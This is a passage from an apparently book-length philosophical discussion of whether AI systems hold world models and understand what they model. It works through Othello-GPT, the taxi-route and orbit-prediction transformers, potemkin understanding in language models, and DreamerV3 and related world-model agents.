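*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report by Jennifer Lin and three co-authors, concludes that Othello-GPT most likely works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. A person with a list of moves would probably replay the game from the start instead, turning over the trapped discs after each move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes one of the network's rules, which Lin's team found in a single artificial neuron. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

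As stated, this rule doesn't check what colour the discs were or what is on D4. It could give the wrong answer if the move to A4 trapped discs in another direction, unless other rules corrected it. A sceptic can therefore say that the network has no model of Othello, only a large collection of shortcuts that usually give the same answers as one.

Nanda's team also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which further supports the sceptic. With few empty squares left, the network may need only simpler clues to find the legal moves, such as whether discs of one colour surround a square. The stored board also becomes less accurate near the end of the game.

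However, how a system produces a model doesn't settle whether it has one. A seating plan that waiters use to find guests is still a seating plan whether the head waiter updates it by one general procedure or by a hundred special rules about particular tables. The same is true of the stored board, because the edits test how the network uses it, not how the network produces it. The edits work even in the second half of the game, where Nanda and colleagues used them to reduce the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The shortcuts for late positions therefore seem to operate alongside the board rather than replace it.

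The network's design also favours local rules. It makes each prediction in a single pass through its eight layers, so it can't replay up to 60 moves one at a time. One reader of the report by Lin's team suggested that a collection of local rules may be close to the best method available to such a network.

The sceptic still has a point, because Othello-GPT could have a good model of the position but a much poorer grasp of the principle that produces it. Someone who knows how trapping works could play on a ten-by-ten board straight away, but a rule about A4 and its neighbours doesn't cover the added squares. On Wilkenfeld's view that understanding is a kind of compression, hundreds of such rules are a poor substitute for one sentence stating the rule of the game. A further doubt is that the version trained on human games can treat the same position differently after different openings. The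 next case examines this kind of incoherence.

### A game or only lists of moves

Even if the network has a model, it may be a model of something other than a board game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) takes the network's model to be of Othello itself, since the words in the lists represent moves, and the moves and rules together determine a board. But it is people who use the words to represent moves. One could also describe the stored board as variables that summarise which words may come next. This is an example of a problem Williams raises, that an internal structure may match something in the world only because both match some other structure, such as a pattern in text, that explains the system's success.

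The lists don't even determine which square is which. Rotating an Othello board by 180° or reflecting it across either diagonal leaves the starting position unchanged and every legal game legal, so there are four ways to match the words to the squares of a real board. The network could not learn which is right from any number of games, just as the octopus could not learn the points of the compass.

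This matters less for Othello than it would for coconuts, because the game doesn't depend on any particular board. People can play it by post, and the 20 million training games took place entirely inside a computer. The program that generated them had to keep track of the position in some form to make only legal moves, so the position helped to cause the lists of moves. The network's stored board matches that position. This is a good reason to say the network models the game and not just the lists, if "the game" means an abstract set of positions and legal moves.

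A network trained on random moves models only part of what people mean by Othello, though, because it doesn't need the idea of winning to predict the next move. Li and colleagues used their edits to find which squares affected each prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the one trained on human games, many other squares also affected the prediction, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

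### The six questions

1. Othello-GPT observes a list of moves but not a board. It arguably envisages the board, since it forms a state for each square from a list that never mentions the colours of discs.

2. It holds a model of the current position. The accuracy of the linear probes and the controls with untrained networks make it unlikely that the probes invented it.

3. It uses the model, because its predictions change to fit an edited board. The one-layer network has much of the same information but fails here.

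4. After an edit, the stored board is wrong about the game that the moves describe. If training gives states a function, this is an error by the network's own standard, but people chose the task and generated the games. An illegal prediction has no consequences for the network once training is over.

5. Its use of the model carries over to new games, openings missing from its training and even impossible positions. Nothing suggests that it would carry over to a larger board, and its predictions become less reliable late in the game.

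6. Nobody has given a reason to think that Othello-GPT experiences anything. If understanding requires experience, it doesn't understand Othello, however accurate its stored board is. If not, it has a fair claim to understand which moves are possible in a position, but hardly any claim to understand why a player would want to make them.

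## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without a coherent model

The edits to Othello-GPT's stored board show that a network can use a position to choose its next move, but not that it treats a position the same way regardless of the moves that led to it, as it should if it has one model of the game. Keyon Vafa and his colleagues used taxi routes to test networks for this kind of consistency, and later examined what a network that predicts orbits has learned about gravity. In both studies, the networks made excellent predictions despite serious gaps in what they had learned.

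### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 junctions. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained transformers to predict the next item without giving them the map. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the team randomly altered street lengths to mimic traffic, and a third from random walks.

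All three networks seemed to have learned the city's layout. For starts and destinations that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of their routes were drivable, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could identify the current junction from each network's internal activity in at least 91% of cases.

A variant of the game Connect-4 shows why legal moves are weak evidence of a model. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when the chosen column is full.

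### Two tests that look further ahead

Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two tests that cover more than the next turn. A simple example is a town with one two-way street and four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east. Every ride starts at A.

| Route from A | Arrives at | Possible next turns | Is "east, east" possible next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| east | B | east or west | yes |
| east, east, west | B | east or west | yes |
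| east, east | C | east or west | no |

The compression test compares routes that end in the same place, such as the two that end at B. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. The distinction test compares routes that end in different places, such as B and C. Both junctions allow east or west, so looking one turn ahead doesn't distinguish them. But a taxi can go east twice from B, while from C it would run off the end of the street. A network that allowed every direction everywhere would pass the compression test and fail the distinction test, so both are necessary.

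In the experiments, a direction counted as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. The compression score is the average share of route pairs that the network treated exactly alike. Distinction precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and distinction recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
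|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. A network fails on a pair of routes if it gives a turn a probability of 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other, although the difference would hardly ever affect a journey. This strictness may explain some of the low scores, but it can't explain why the networks trained on shortest routes also missed most of the real differences between places.

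The team also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their method kept the real junctions and added a false street only when it could not draw a route without one. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To test whether occasional errors could explain this, the team added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

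Finally, they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the network trained on shortest routes completed 69% of its journeys. At 10%, it completed 8%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly two-thirds of journeys would have had no detour at the lower rate (0.99^38 is about 0.68). The network therefore seems to have hardly ever recovered from even one detour.

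The network trained on random routes handled detours much better, still completing 74% of its journeys when three-quarters of its turns could be replaced. So a network can cope with detours even though nobody can draw a sensible map from its routes. This network's training had included many odd turns, so detours were less novel, and its near-perfect distinction scores suggest that it tracked its location even if it didn't treat every route to the same place alike.

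The same contrast appeared in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games failed to treat most pairs of openings that lead to the same board as equivalent, and it failed at once when the team forced unexpected moves. The version trained on random games did well on both tests. The team also gave language models puzzles about who sits where in a row of three. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one solution, but it scored only 0.21 for compression. When two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it usually gave different answers about what could follow from each.

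### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses with the sun at one focus. His laws predicted where a planet would be, but Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also acts on cannonballs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns the force behind them.

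Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a list of the positions of up to ten planets. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The team then trained the network a little further to compute forces instead of positions. The idea is that a learner reveals its assumptions when it has to generalise from little data. Someone who knows Newton's law needs only a few examples to see that the numbers are forces and fill in the rest. The law is

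F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. A simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same share of examples.

In a larger experiment, the team trained the network on forces from thousands of systems, then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits some data, to find the law its predictions followed. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The search found the correct law all five times when applied to the program with access to the true state.

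Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it made up a new law for each sample. The odd formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a search that has to return a formula will return one even when the predictions are bad. The force on a planet also depends on the planet's mass, which the network can't infer from its path because these simulations left out the pull of planets on one another and on the sun. The team tried to compensate by giving the network two true forces from each test system. The network also failed in the experiment on our solar system, which avoids this problem because the team scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1.

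When Othello networks that had learned to predict moves were trained further to report the whole board, the boards they reported often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks seemed to recover only as much of the board as they needed to predict a move. The earlier training was still useful, since a transformer that had learned to predict moves could then learn to say which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

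### A reply about coordinates and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the orbit network's failure to how it received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, bin 3,570 was therefore no more closely related to bin 3,571 than to any other. Training only partly fixed this. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear fit to the original network's representations of the bins recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. Without reliable distances, the network was unlikely to compute a force that depends on distance.

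They trained new networks on simpler simulations, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding some noise so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for forces was only about 0.9. With two, the probes read the forces better than the dimensions, and the R² for forces rose to about 0.999.

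Two positions are enough because of how Newton's mechanics works. Over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, in units that make its acceleration 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 units of time. At its rightmost point its horizontal position is 1, and one step earlier it was 0.980. If it coasted in a straight line, it would move to 2 × 1 − 0.980 = 1.020. Gravity reduces this by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which brings the planet back to 0.980. To predict the next position from only the last two, the network has to compute the gravitational pull or something equivalent to it.

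This also makes the discovery of forces less surprising. The same equation gives the pull in each direction by adding and subtracting three successive positions, so a linear probe could find that pull in any network that kept two positions and predicted the third very accurately. The evidence also comes only from probes, not interventions. Since every simulated sun had the same mass, the network could not have learned how force depends on the sun's mass.

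The reply mostly explains the original result rather than overturning it. With better coordinates alone, the network learned Kepler's ellipses. It learned Newton's forces only when the researchers limited how much of the past it could use. The network with the longer memory predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So a more accurate network can have the shallower model. But a shallow model may still be coherent, and few people would say that Kepler understood nothing about orbits because he didn't know the law of gravitation.

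### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models, whose training text covers Newton's law. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and the true force at ten points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force along the rest of the path were poor. This may be only because the models did not identify the numbers as forces, but other work suggests that language models can also fail to apply a concept they have just explained.

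In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give an example from poetry. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. Asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said that it didn't. The paper's title refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

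Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake. A keystone is their term for a minimal set of questions that only a person who understands the concept could answer correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but gets other uses of the concept wrong. If models can do this, a good exam result doesn't show understanding in a model the way it does in a person.

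The team used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to classify examples, produce its own and edit existing ones. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks the model got wrong, except in classification, where the rate is scaled so that 1 means pure guessing.

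| Task | Average potemkin rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The rate is scaled so that guessing, which misclassifies half of the examples, scores 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. This is lower than 0.55 might suggest, but still high for models that had just given the right definition.

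The weakest point is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Teachers have met students who can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one in a game. If such students are common, a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding in people too, and the gap isn't peculiar to machines. Some of the marking also involved judgement, such as deciding whether an internet forum post shows a particular psychological bias. The rhyming example is harder to dismiss, because a person who can explain the scheme and hear that a word doesn't fit would normally choose another word. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the rates describe how models behaved in early 2025 and can't be used as estimates for those of late 2026.

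### Understanding in fragments

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn offers an account of understanding that allows for such uneven results. He proposes that a system understands a property of a target if four conditions hold. First, the system contains an adequate model of part of the target. Second, the model tracks the property without merely memorising cases. Third, stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to parts of the target. Fourth, the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

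"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so a model may simplify or distort. The bridge principles include whatever turns the target into input and the output into a claim about the target, such as the rule that matches each word in Othello-GPT's vocabulary to a square. They belong to the system only if they are fixed in advance, run automatically and form part of its competence. A probe that a researcher trains afterwards can be evidence of a model, but what the probe does isn't part of the system's competence.

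Freeborn suggests testing for memorising by changing something that shouldn't affect the property being predicted and checking that the prediction stays about the same. The compression test for taxi routes does this, since a taxi's route to a junction doesn't affect which streets leave it. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree, which increases as the model becomes more compact and its predictions hold under more kinds of change.

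In one of his worked examples, he returns to Kepler's problem and gives two systems some of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which Kepler had used. The baseline system fits one curve to the planet's longitude over time and another to its latitude. It reproduces the observations and captures some real patterns, such as the times when Mars appears to move backwards. The other assumes that Mars travels on an ellipse around the sun, and estimates from the observations a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of 0.096. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093.

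The second system understands more, because the apparent motions follow from a single orbit. But it was told to look for an ellipse, and Kepler's great discovery was that planetary orbits are ellipses. Freeborn accepts that one could credit much of the understanding to the people who built in this assumption, but replies that Kepler also searched among a limited range of geometrical shapes.

He derives the fractured understanding hypothesis from cases like these. Under this hypothesis, deep learning systems often understand something, but usually in fragments. Their internal variables may not match the natural variables of the system they model, as when Othello-GPT stores "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. They may use many local rules where a few principles would do, and a small change in the input can switch them abruptly from one rule to another. They may learn patterns that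 hold only in the training data. Even when they track the right factors, they may mix these factors together so that none can be reused separately.

He thinks this is common because training does little to encourage anything better. A flexible network can fit its data with a patchwork, and small improvements tend to lead to one. Once the network makes few errors, nothing pushes it toward a more coherent model. In the network that learned to add modulo 113, a penalty on large weights provided that push.

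Freeborn borrows a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part gives no support to the others. A coherent street map is the opposite, because evidence from one journey that a street runs east from a junction applies to every journey through that junction. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes seem to have had to relearn much of this for each way of arriving at a junction.

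### Whether people do any better

Human understanding is patchy too, as Freeborn says. A physicist catches a ball without using Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon. People's mental maps also contain errors. In 1978, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, when it is actually to the west. People seem to infer this from the fact that Nevada is east of California.

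This is a good reply to the claim that an incoherent model is no model at all, because by that standard most people would have no model of the United States. It is a weaker defence of the taxi networks. A driver with a distorted map who meets a closed road can usually find another way, and someone who sees Reno in an atlas can correct the mistake and keep the correction. The network trained on shortest routes had no way to detect that two of its routes implied different streets, and its performance collapsed after small disturbances. A system's ability to detect a conflict between fragments and act on it matters more than the number of fragments. Networks trained on a single task have mostly lacked this ability, though these experiments don't show that a machine couldn't have it.

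### How accurate and how unified

Berrisford requires only that a model be accurate enough to be useful. By this standard, the network trained on shortest routes has a good enough model of Manhattan when every street is open, but a useless one when roadworks force a detour at one turn in ten. The network itself is the same in both cases, so it would be odd if the roadworks stopped it from being a thinker.

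One way to resolve this is to specify what each network models. The taxi network has a useful model of the shortest journeys between junctions but a poor model of the streets those journeys use. The orbit network has a very accurate model of paths but almost no model of forces. Both can be thinkers about the things they model well. Whether a network counts as a thinker then depends less on a general threshold of accuracy than on not overstating what it models. A test score alone can't settle what that is, because a model of journeys and a model of streets get the same score until a road is closed.

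A thinker in Berrisford's sense doesn't need a single unified model, since physicists count as thinkers although they use both wave and particle models of light. But physicists know which model to use for which experiment. A system with inconsistent fragments fails Berrisford's practical test of understanding when it uses the wrong one. GPT-4o defined ABAB accurately and could recognize rhymes well enough to catch its mistake, but it used neither the definition nor that ability when it chose the word. So fragments can be enough to make something a thinker, but how much it understands depends partly on how well they work together.

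### The six questions

1. The taxi networks receive directions and the orbit network receives simulated positions, so neither kind observes streets or planets. Both envisage in a modest sense, because they continue journeys and orbits that are not in their training data.

2. They hold models, but of less than their scores suggest. The taxi networks store the current junction without a consistent map around it. The original orbit network has a model of paths, and there is no sign in it of the force that produces them.

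3. Each turn a taxi network chooses becomes part of the input for its next choice, so its own output guides what it does. But nobody has shown by intervention that it relies on the junction the probe can read, and the trouble with detours suggests that the networks trained on shortest routes also rely on something else.

4. A street that runs the wrong way is an error about Manhattan. It is less clear that it is an error by the network's own standard, because training rewarded the network only for predicting the next item in a route. If a false street never spoiled a prediction, nothing in that history counts against it.

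5. The answer depends on which change one makes. New destinations and new solar systems cause little trouble. Detours defeat the networks trained on shortest routes but not the one trained on random routes, and a request for forces defeats the original orbit network.

6. A perfectly coherent map would bring a network no closer to experiencing a street. Someone who requires experience can therefore set all these tests aside, but would still need some other way to explain why a driver who can cope with a closed road seems to understand the city better than one who can't.

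## DreamerV3: an agent that rehearses actions in a learned model

The taxi and orbit networks predicted what came next in sequences that people had prepared. DreamerV3, a program that learns to play video games and control simulated robots, also predicts what would follow from actions it has not taken, and uses these predictions to get better at these tasks. It comes closer than any earlier machine to what Berrisford means by envisaging, and to Kenneth Craik's idea of trying out alternatives in a small-scale model.

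### Learning from imagined play

DreamerV3 uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher ones. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes its three networks. A world model predicts the results of actions, a critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and an actor chooses what to do.

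In the game Minecraft, the agent receives a picture of 64 by 64 pixels twenty times a second, along with figures for its health and what it is carrying. At each step, the world model does the following:

1. It updates a running memory from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action.
2. From this memory alone, it predicts a compact code for the new picture.
3. It encodes the actual picture, using the memory as well.
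4. From the memory and the code, it reconstructs the picture and predicts the reward and whether the game will continue.

Training compares these predictions with what the game delivered and adjusts the network to reduce the differences.

The model can predict the next code without a picture, so it can also continue without the game. The actor picks an action using the predicted code in place of a real one, and the model then predicts the code that follows. In training, this runs for 16 steps at a time, starting from stored moments of real play. The actor learns only from these imagined sequences, and the critic learns mostly from them.

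Suppose the agent is standing at a crafting table with planks and sticks, and the critic expects 2.5 more points from here. In one imagined sequence, the agent turns to the table, makes a wooden pickaxe for one point, and walks to some stone, where the critic expects a further 2.0 points. In another, it wanders into a forest, earns nothing, and ends up where the critic expects 2.4. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.997, so the two sequences are worth

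pickaxe: 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 0 + 0.997³ × 2.0 ≈ 2.98

forest: 0.997³ × 2.4 ≈ 2.38

The numbers are invented, and the full formula also mixes in some of the critic's estimates from intermediate steps. The pickaxe sequence scores 0.48 above the critic's estimate of 2.5, so training makes its actions more likely, even though the agent has not actually made a pickaxe. The forest sequence scores 0.12 below the estimate, so training makes its actions less likely.

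DreamerV3 imagines only sixteen steps ahead, or 0.8 seconds of Minecraft, so most of its foresight has to come from the critic, which estimates later rewards. The critic's foresight is also limited, because a reward five minutes (6,000 steps) away is discounted to less than a ten-millionth of its value.

DreamerV3 also imagines the results of actions only during training. During play, the actor picks each action based on the current memory and code, "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues put it. Craik's organism, by contrast, tries out alternatives before each choice.

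### The diamond and the missing parts

A player has to collect or make a series of items, from logs and planks to an iron pickaxe, to get a diamond in Minecraft, and the game generates a new landscape each time. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 from scratch ten times without showing it any human play, and it found diamonds in every run within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. None of the algorithms they compared it with got beyond the iron pickaxe.

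At the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of Minecraft episodes, according to Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that poor long-term memory may be the cause. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks break faster than in the normal game. Breaking a block normally requires holding a button for hundreds of steps, and an untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would pick the same action 400 times in a row with a probability of about 10^−560.

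The team removed parts of DreamerV3 one at a time on 14 varied tasks to find out which mattered. Every technique for keeping the learning stable helped on average, though each was critical only for some tasks. The team also tested what shapes the model's internal codes, which normally have to be useful both for reconstructing pictures and for predicting rewards and values. DreamerV3 depended much more on the pictures, so its model is shaped more by how the game looks than by what earns points.

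### Video models and interactive scenes

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, compared the same agent, Dreamer 4, with and without practice in imagination, which none of those tests did. Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. It first learned to predict the recordings and imitate the players, then practised inside its own model. The practice raised its success rates and made it faster, and helped most with the hardest items. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, it found a diamond in 0.7%. It made an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared with 11% for an agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3.

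People can also play inside Dreamer 4's model, which generates each image in response to the mouse and keyboard. In a test of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, a human player could complete 14, compared with five in an earlier model, Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add a large structure that the player hadn't built.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of a clip in its own compact code rather than as pictures. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), less than 62 hours of robot video was enough to turn it into a model that predicts the effects of a robot arm's movements. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the arm could grasp and move objects in new surroundings by planning with this model, although people supplied the subgoals. Unlike DreamerV3, this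 robot uses its model to look ahead while acting.

The systems differ in how far ahead they can usefully predict.

| System | What it predicts | How far |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | codes, pictures and rewards | 16 steps in training; 45 frames in demonstrations |
| Dreamer 4 | interactive video and rewards | no fixed limit, but it can refer back only 9.6 seconds |
| V-JEPA 2 | codes for video, and the next action in a kitchen | about one second ahead in the kitchen test |
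| Genie 3 | interactive scenes | several minutes, according to Google DeepMind in 2025 |

Genie 3 produces longer scenes but gives its users fewer actions to choose from. They can move the camera and press one general-purpose button. Hafner and colleagues say that it still struggles with the exact physics of objects.

By late 2026, the term "world model" had become ambiguous. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. It adds that one can see an implicit model of the world even in a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. This has been proved under certain conditions.

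### A theorem about general agents

Engineers built a world model into DreamerV3. Other agents are built without one and learn which actions work in which situations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that even these agents must contain a model of their environment if they can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions, and the probability P that an action leads from one given state to another never changes. A goal is a chain of subgoals, or a choice between several chains, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest chain. The agent always acts in the same way given the same history and goal. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of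 success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent can go left and aim for the door to open at most r times in ten presses, or go right and aim for more than r openings. Going right is better when r is 6, because the chance of more than six openings is 65%, but going left is better when r is 7, because the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent switches sides between these two bets, so an observer can infer, without seeing the door, that it opens about seven times in ten.

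A less reliable agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. If it achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on all goals up to depth 101, the bound guarantees that the estimate for this door is within about 0.07 of the true value. At depth 1,001, the error is at most about 0.02. The method also worked in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, even though the agents failed some goals completely. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

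The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern the very next state. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. It will press the button rather than kick the door whether their chances of success are 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from the agent's choices, even if every choice is optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a thermostat has a model. They argue that their theorem gives much better evidence of a model than the good regulator theorem does.

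The theorem also allows general agents to be ignorant of rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 101 could be wrong by nearly five times the true probability. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and choose partly at random. Such random agents must still learn about their environment, but the model recovered from them is less accurate. The paper also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

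The result brings the two main accounts of understanding closer together, because a broad enough ability guarantees that the agent has the information in a model. But the agent "contains" a model only in a weak sense. An imaginary table listing the best action for every history and goal would pass the same test, and an observer could extract the probabilities from it with the same bets. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan, and that they make no deeper claim about what it knows. The evidence that DreamerV3 uses its model comes from its design and from experiments. The theorem hardly applies to DreamerV3, because the agent sees only part of its surroundings and usually fails to find a diamond.

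### Whether predicting codes is imagining

Envisaging, in Berrisford's sense, doesn't require images, since a code can be a model as well as a picture can. DreamerV3 can turn its predicted codes into pictures, but its actor never receives them, and V-JEPA 2 produces no pictures. Neither system imagines if imagining means having a mental image, and "imagination" may seem too grand a word for predicting lists of numbers. However, some people report having no mental images at all and still plan their holidays.

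Realistic pictures are poor evidence of envisaging. The unwanted buildings in Oasis might look realistic, but they did not follow from what the player had done. To help someone choose between actions, a model's predictions have to change in the right way when the action changes. By that standard, a blurred prediction that a particular block will break is more useful than a sharp image of a castle unrelated to the player's action.

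A better objection is that DreamerV3 doesn't choose what it imagines. The training program picks the starting points and stops each imagined sequence after 16 steps, regardless of what is happening in it. A person worried about an interview can rehearse the difficult question again and again. DreamerV3's envisaging is therefore less flexible than a person's, but Berrisford's definition doesn't require a thinker to choose what it envisages.

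### Borrowed goals and a model of its own

DreamerV3's purposes seem to come from the people who chose its rewards. It looks for diamonds because it gets a point for finding one. The researchers took the list of 12 rewarded items from a competition, and if the list had rewarded only collecting dirt, the agent would have learned to collect dirt.

It seems fair to call DreamerV3's goals borrowed, but not just because they came from outside. People also get goals from outside. Natural selection gave them their taste for sugar, and parents who make a child practise the piano may give her an ambition that becomes her own. But she can later give up the piano, whereas DreamerV3 can't revise its list of rewards. It also has nothing at stake, because when its character dies, the episode ends and another begins. The researchers deducted 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost, but they chose that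 figure too, and didn't investigate whether the deduction helped.

People set DreamerV3's goals, but it doesn't follow that its model has only derived intentionality. A surveyor may measure a hillside only because a client is paying her, but her beliefs are still about the hillside, and the client's wishes don't make them true. DreamerV3's predictions and goals likewise have separate standards. Suppose its model predicts that a wooden pickaxe will collect a diamond in Minecraft. When the agent tries it, the ore breaks and leaves nothing, the next pictures contradict the prediction, and training corrects the model. The prediction is wrong however many points a diamond is worth. The tests in which pictures mattered more than rewards support this separation, since they show that the model's codes come mostly from learning to predict what the agent sees.

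On theories that derive meaning from selection or learning, this gives DreamerV3 a good claim to having states that are about the game in their own right. In this respect, it resembles the imagined robot bee that learns from its own dances. A critic can reply that engineers also chose prediction as the training objective. But pigeon fanciers breed birds for their homing ability, and nobody concludes that a pigeon's sense of direction is about the fancier's wishes. The comparison isn't exact, because pigeons had a use for that sense before anyone bred them. It also wouldn't persuade Searle, who would treat the codes like the slips of paper in his room.

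Dreamer 4 is more capable than DreamerV3 but has a weaker claim to being a thinker. If its model were wrong about what a wooden pickaxe does to diamond ore, the agent could practise the mistake in imagination indefinitely, because nothing it did during training could produce a frame from the actual game that contradicted the model. Only the recordings of people playing could correct it, and perhaps none of those players ever tried this.

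### The six questions

1. DreamerV3 observes the game through its pictures and envisages what would follow from actions it has not taken. A robot that plans with V-JEPA 2 also envisages while it acts.

2. It holds a model that can run for a while with the pictures cut off, so it passes the test of working in its object's absence. Nobody needs a probe to find this model, because the engineers built a place for it.

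3. The actor learns from the model's predictions and acts on its current state, so the agent uses the model itself. The theorem about general agents doesn't establish use of this kind.

4. A false prediction is an error about the game, and DreamerV3's own play can expose it. The goals come from other people, but the facts that make the prediction false do not depend on those goals.

5. Every Minecraft world is new to the agent, and it still makes progress. The same program learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but it had to learn each one from scratch. What it knows about Minecraft is no help to it in another game.

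6. If imagining is by definition a conscious experience, a person who doubts that DreamerV3 has experiences should withdraw the word "imagine" as well as "understand". The agent would still predict the results of actions it had not taken, and it would still play better for having done so.

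## A large language model in 2026: its concepts, its beliefs and where the system ends

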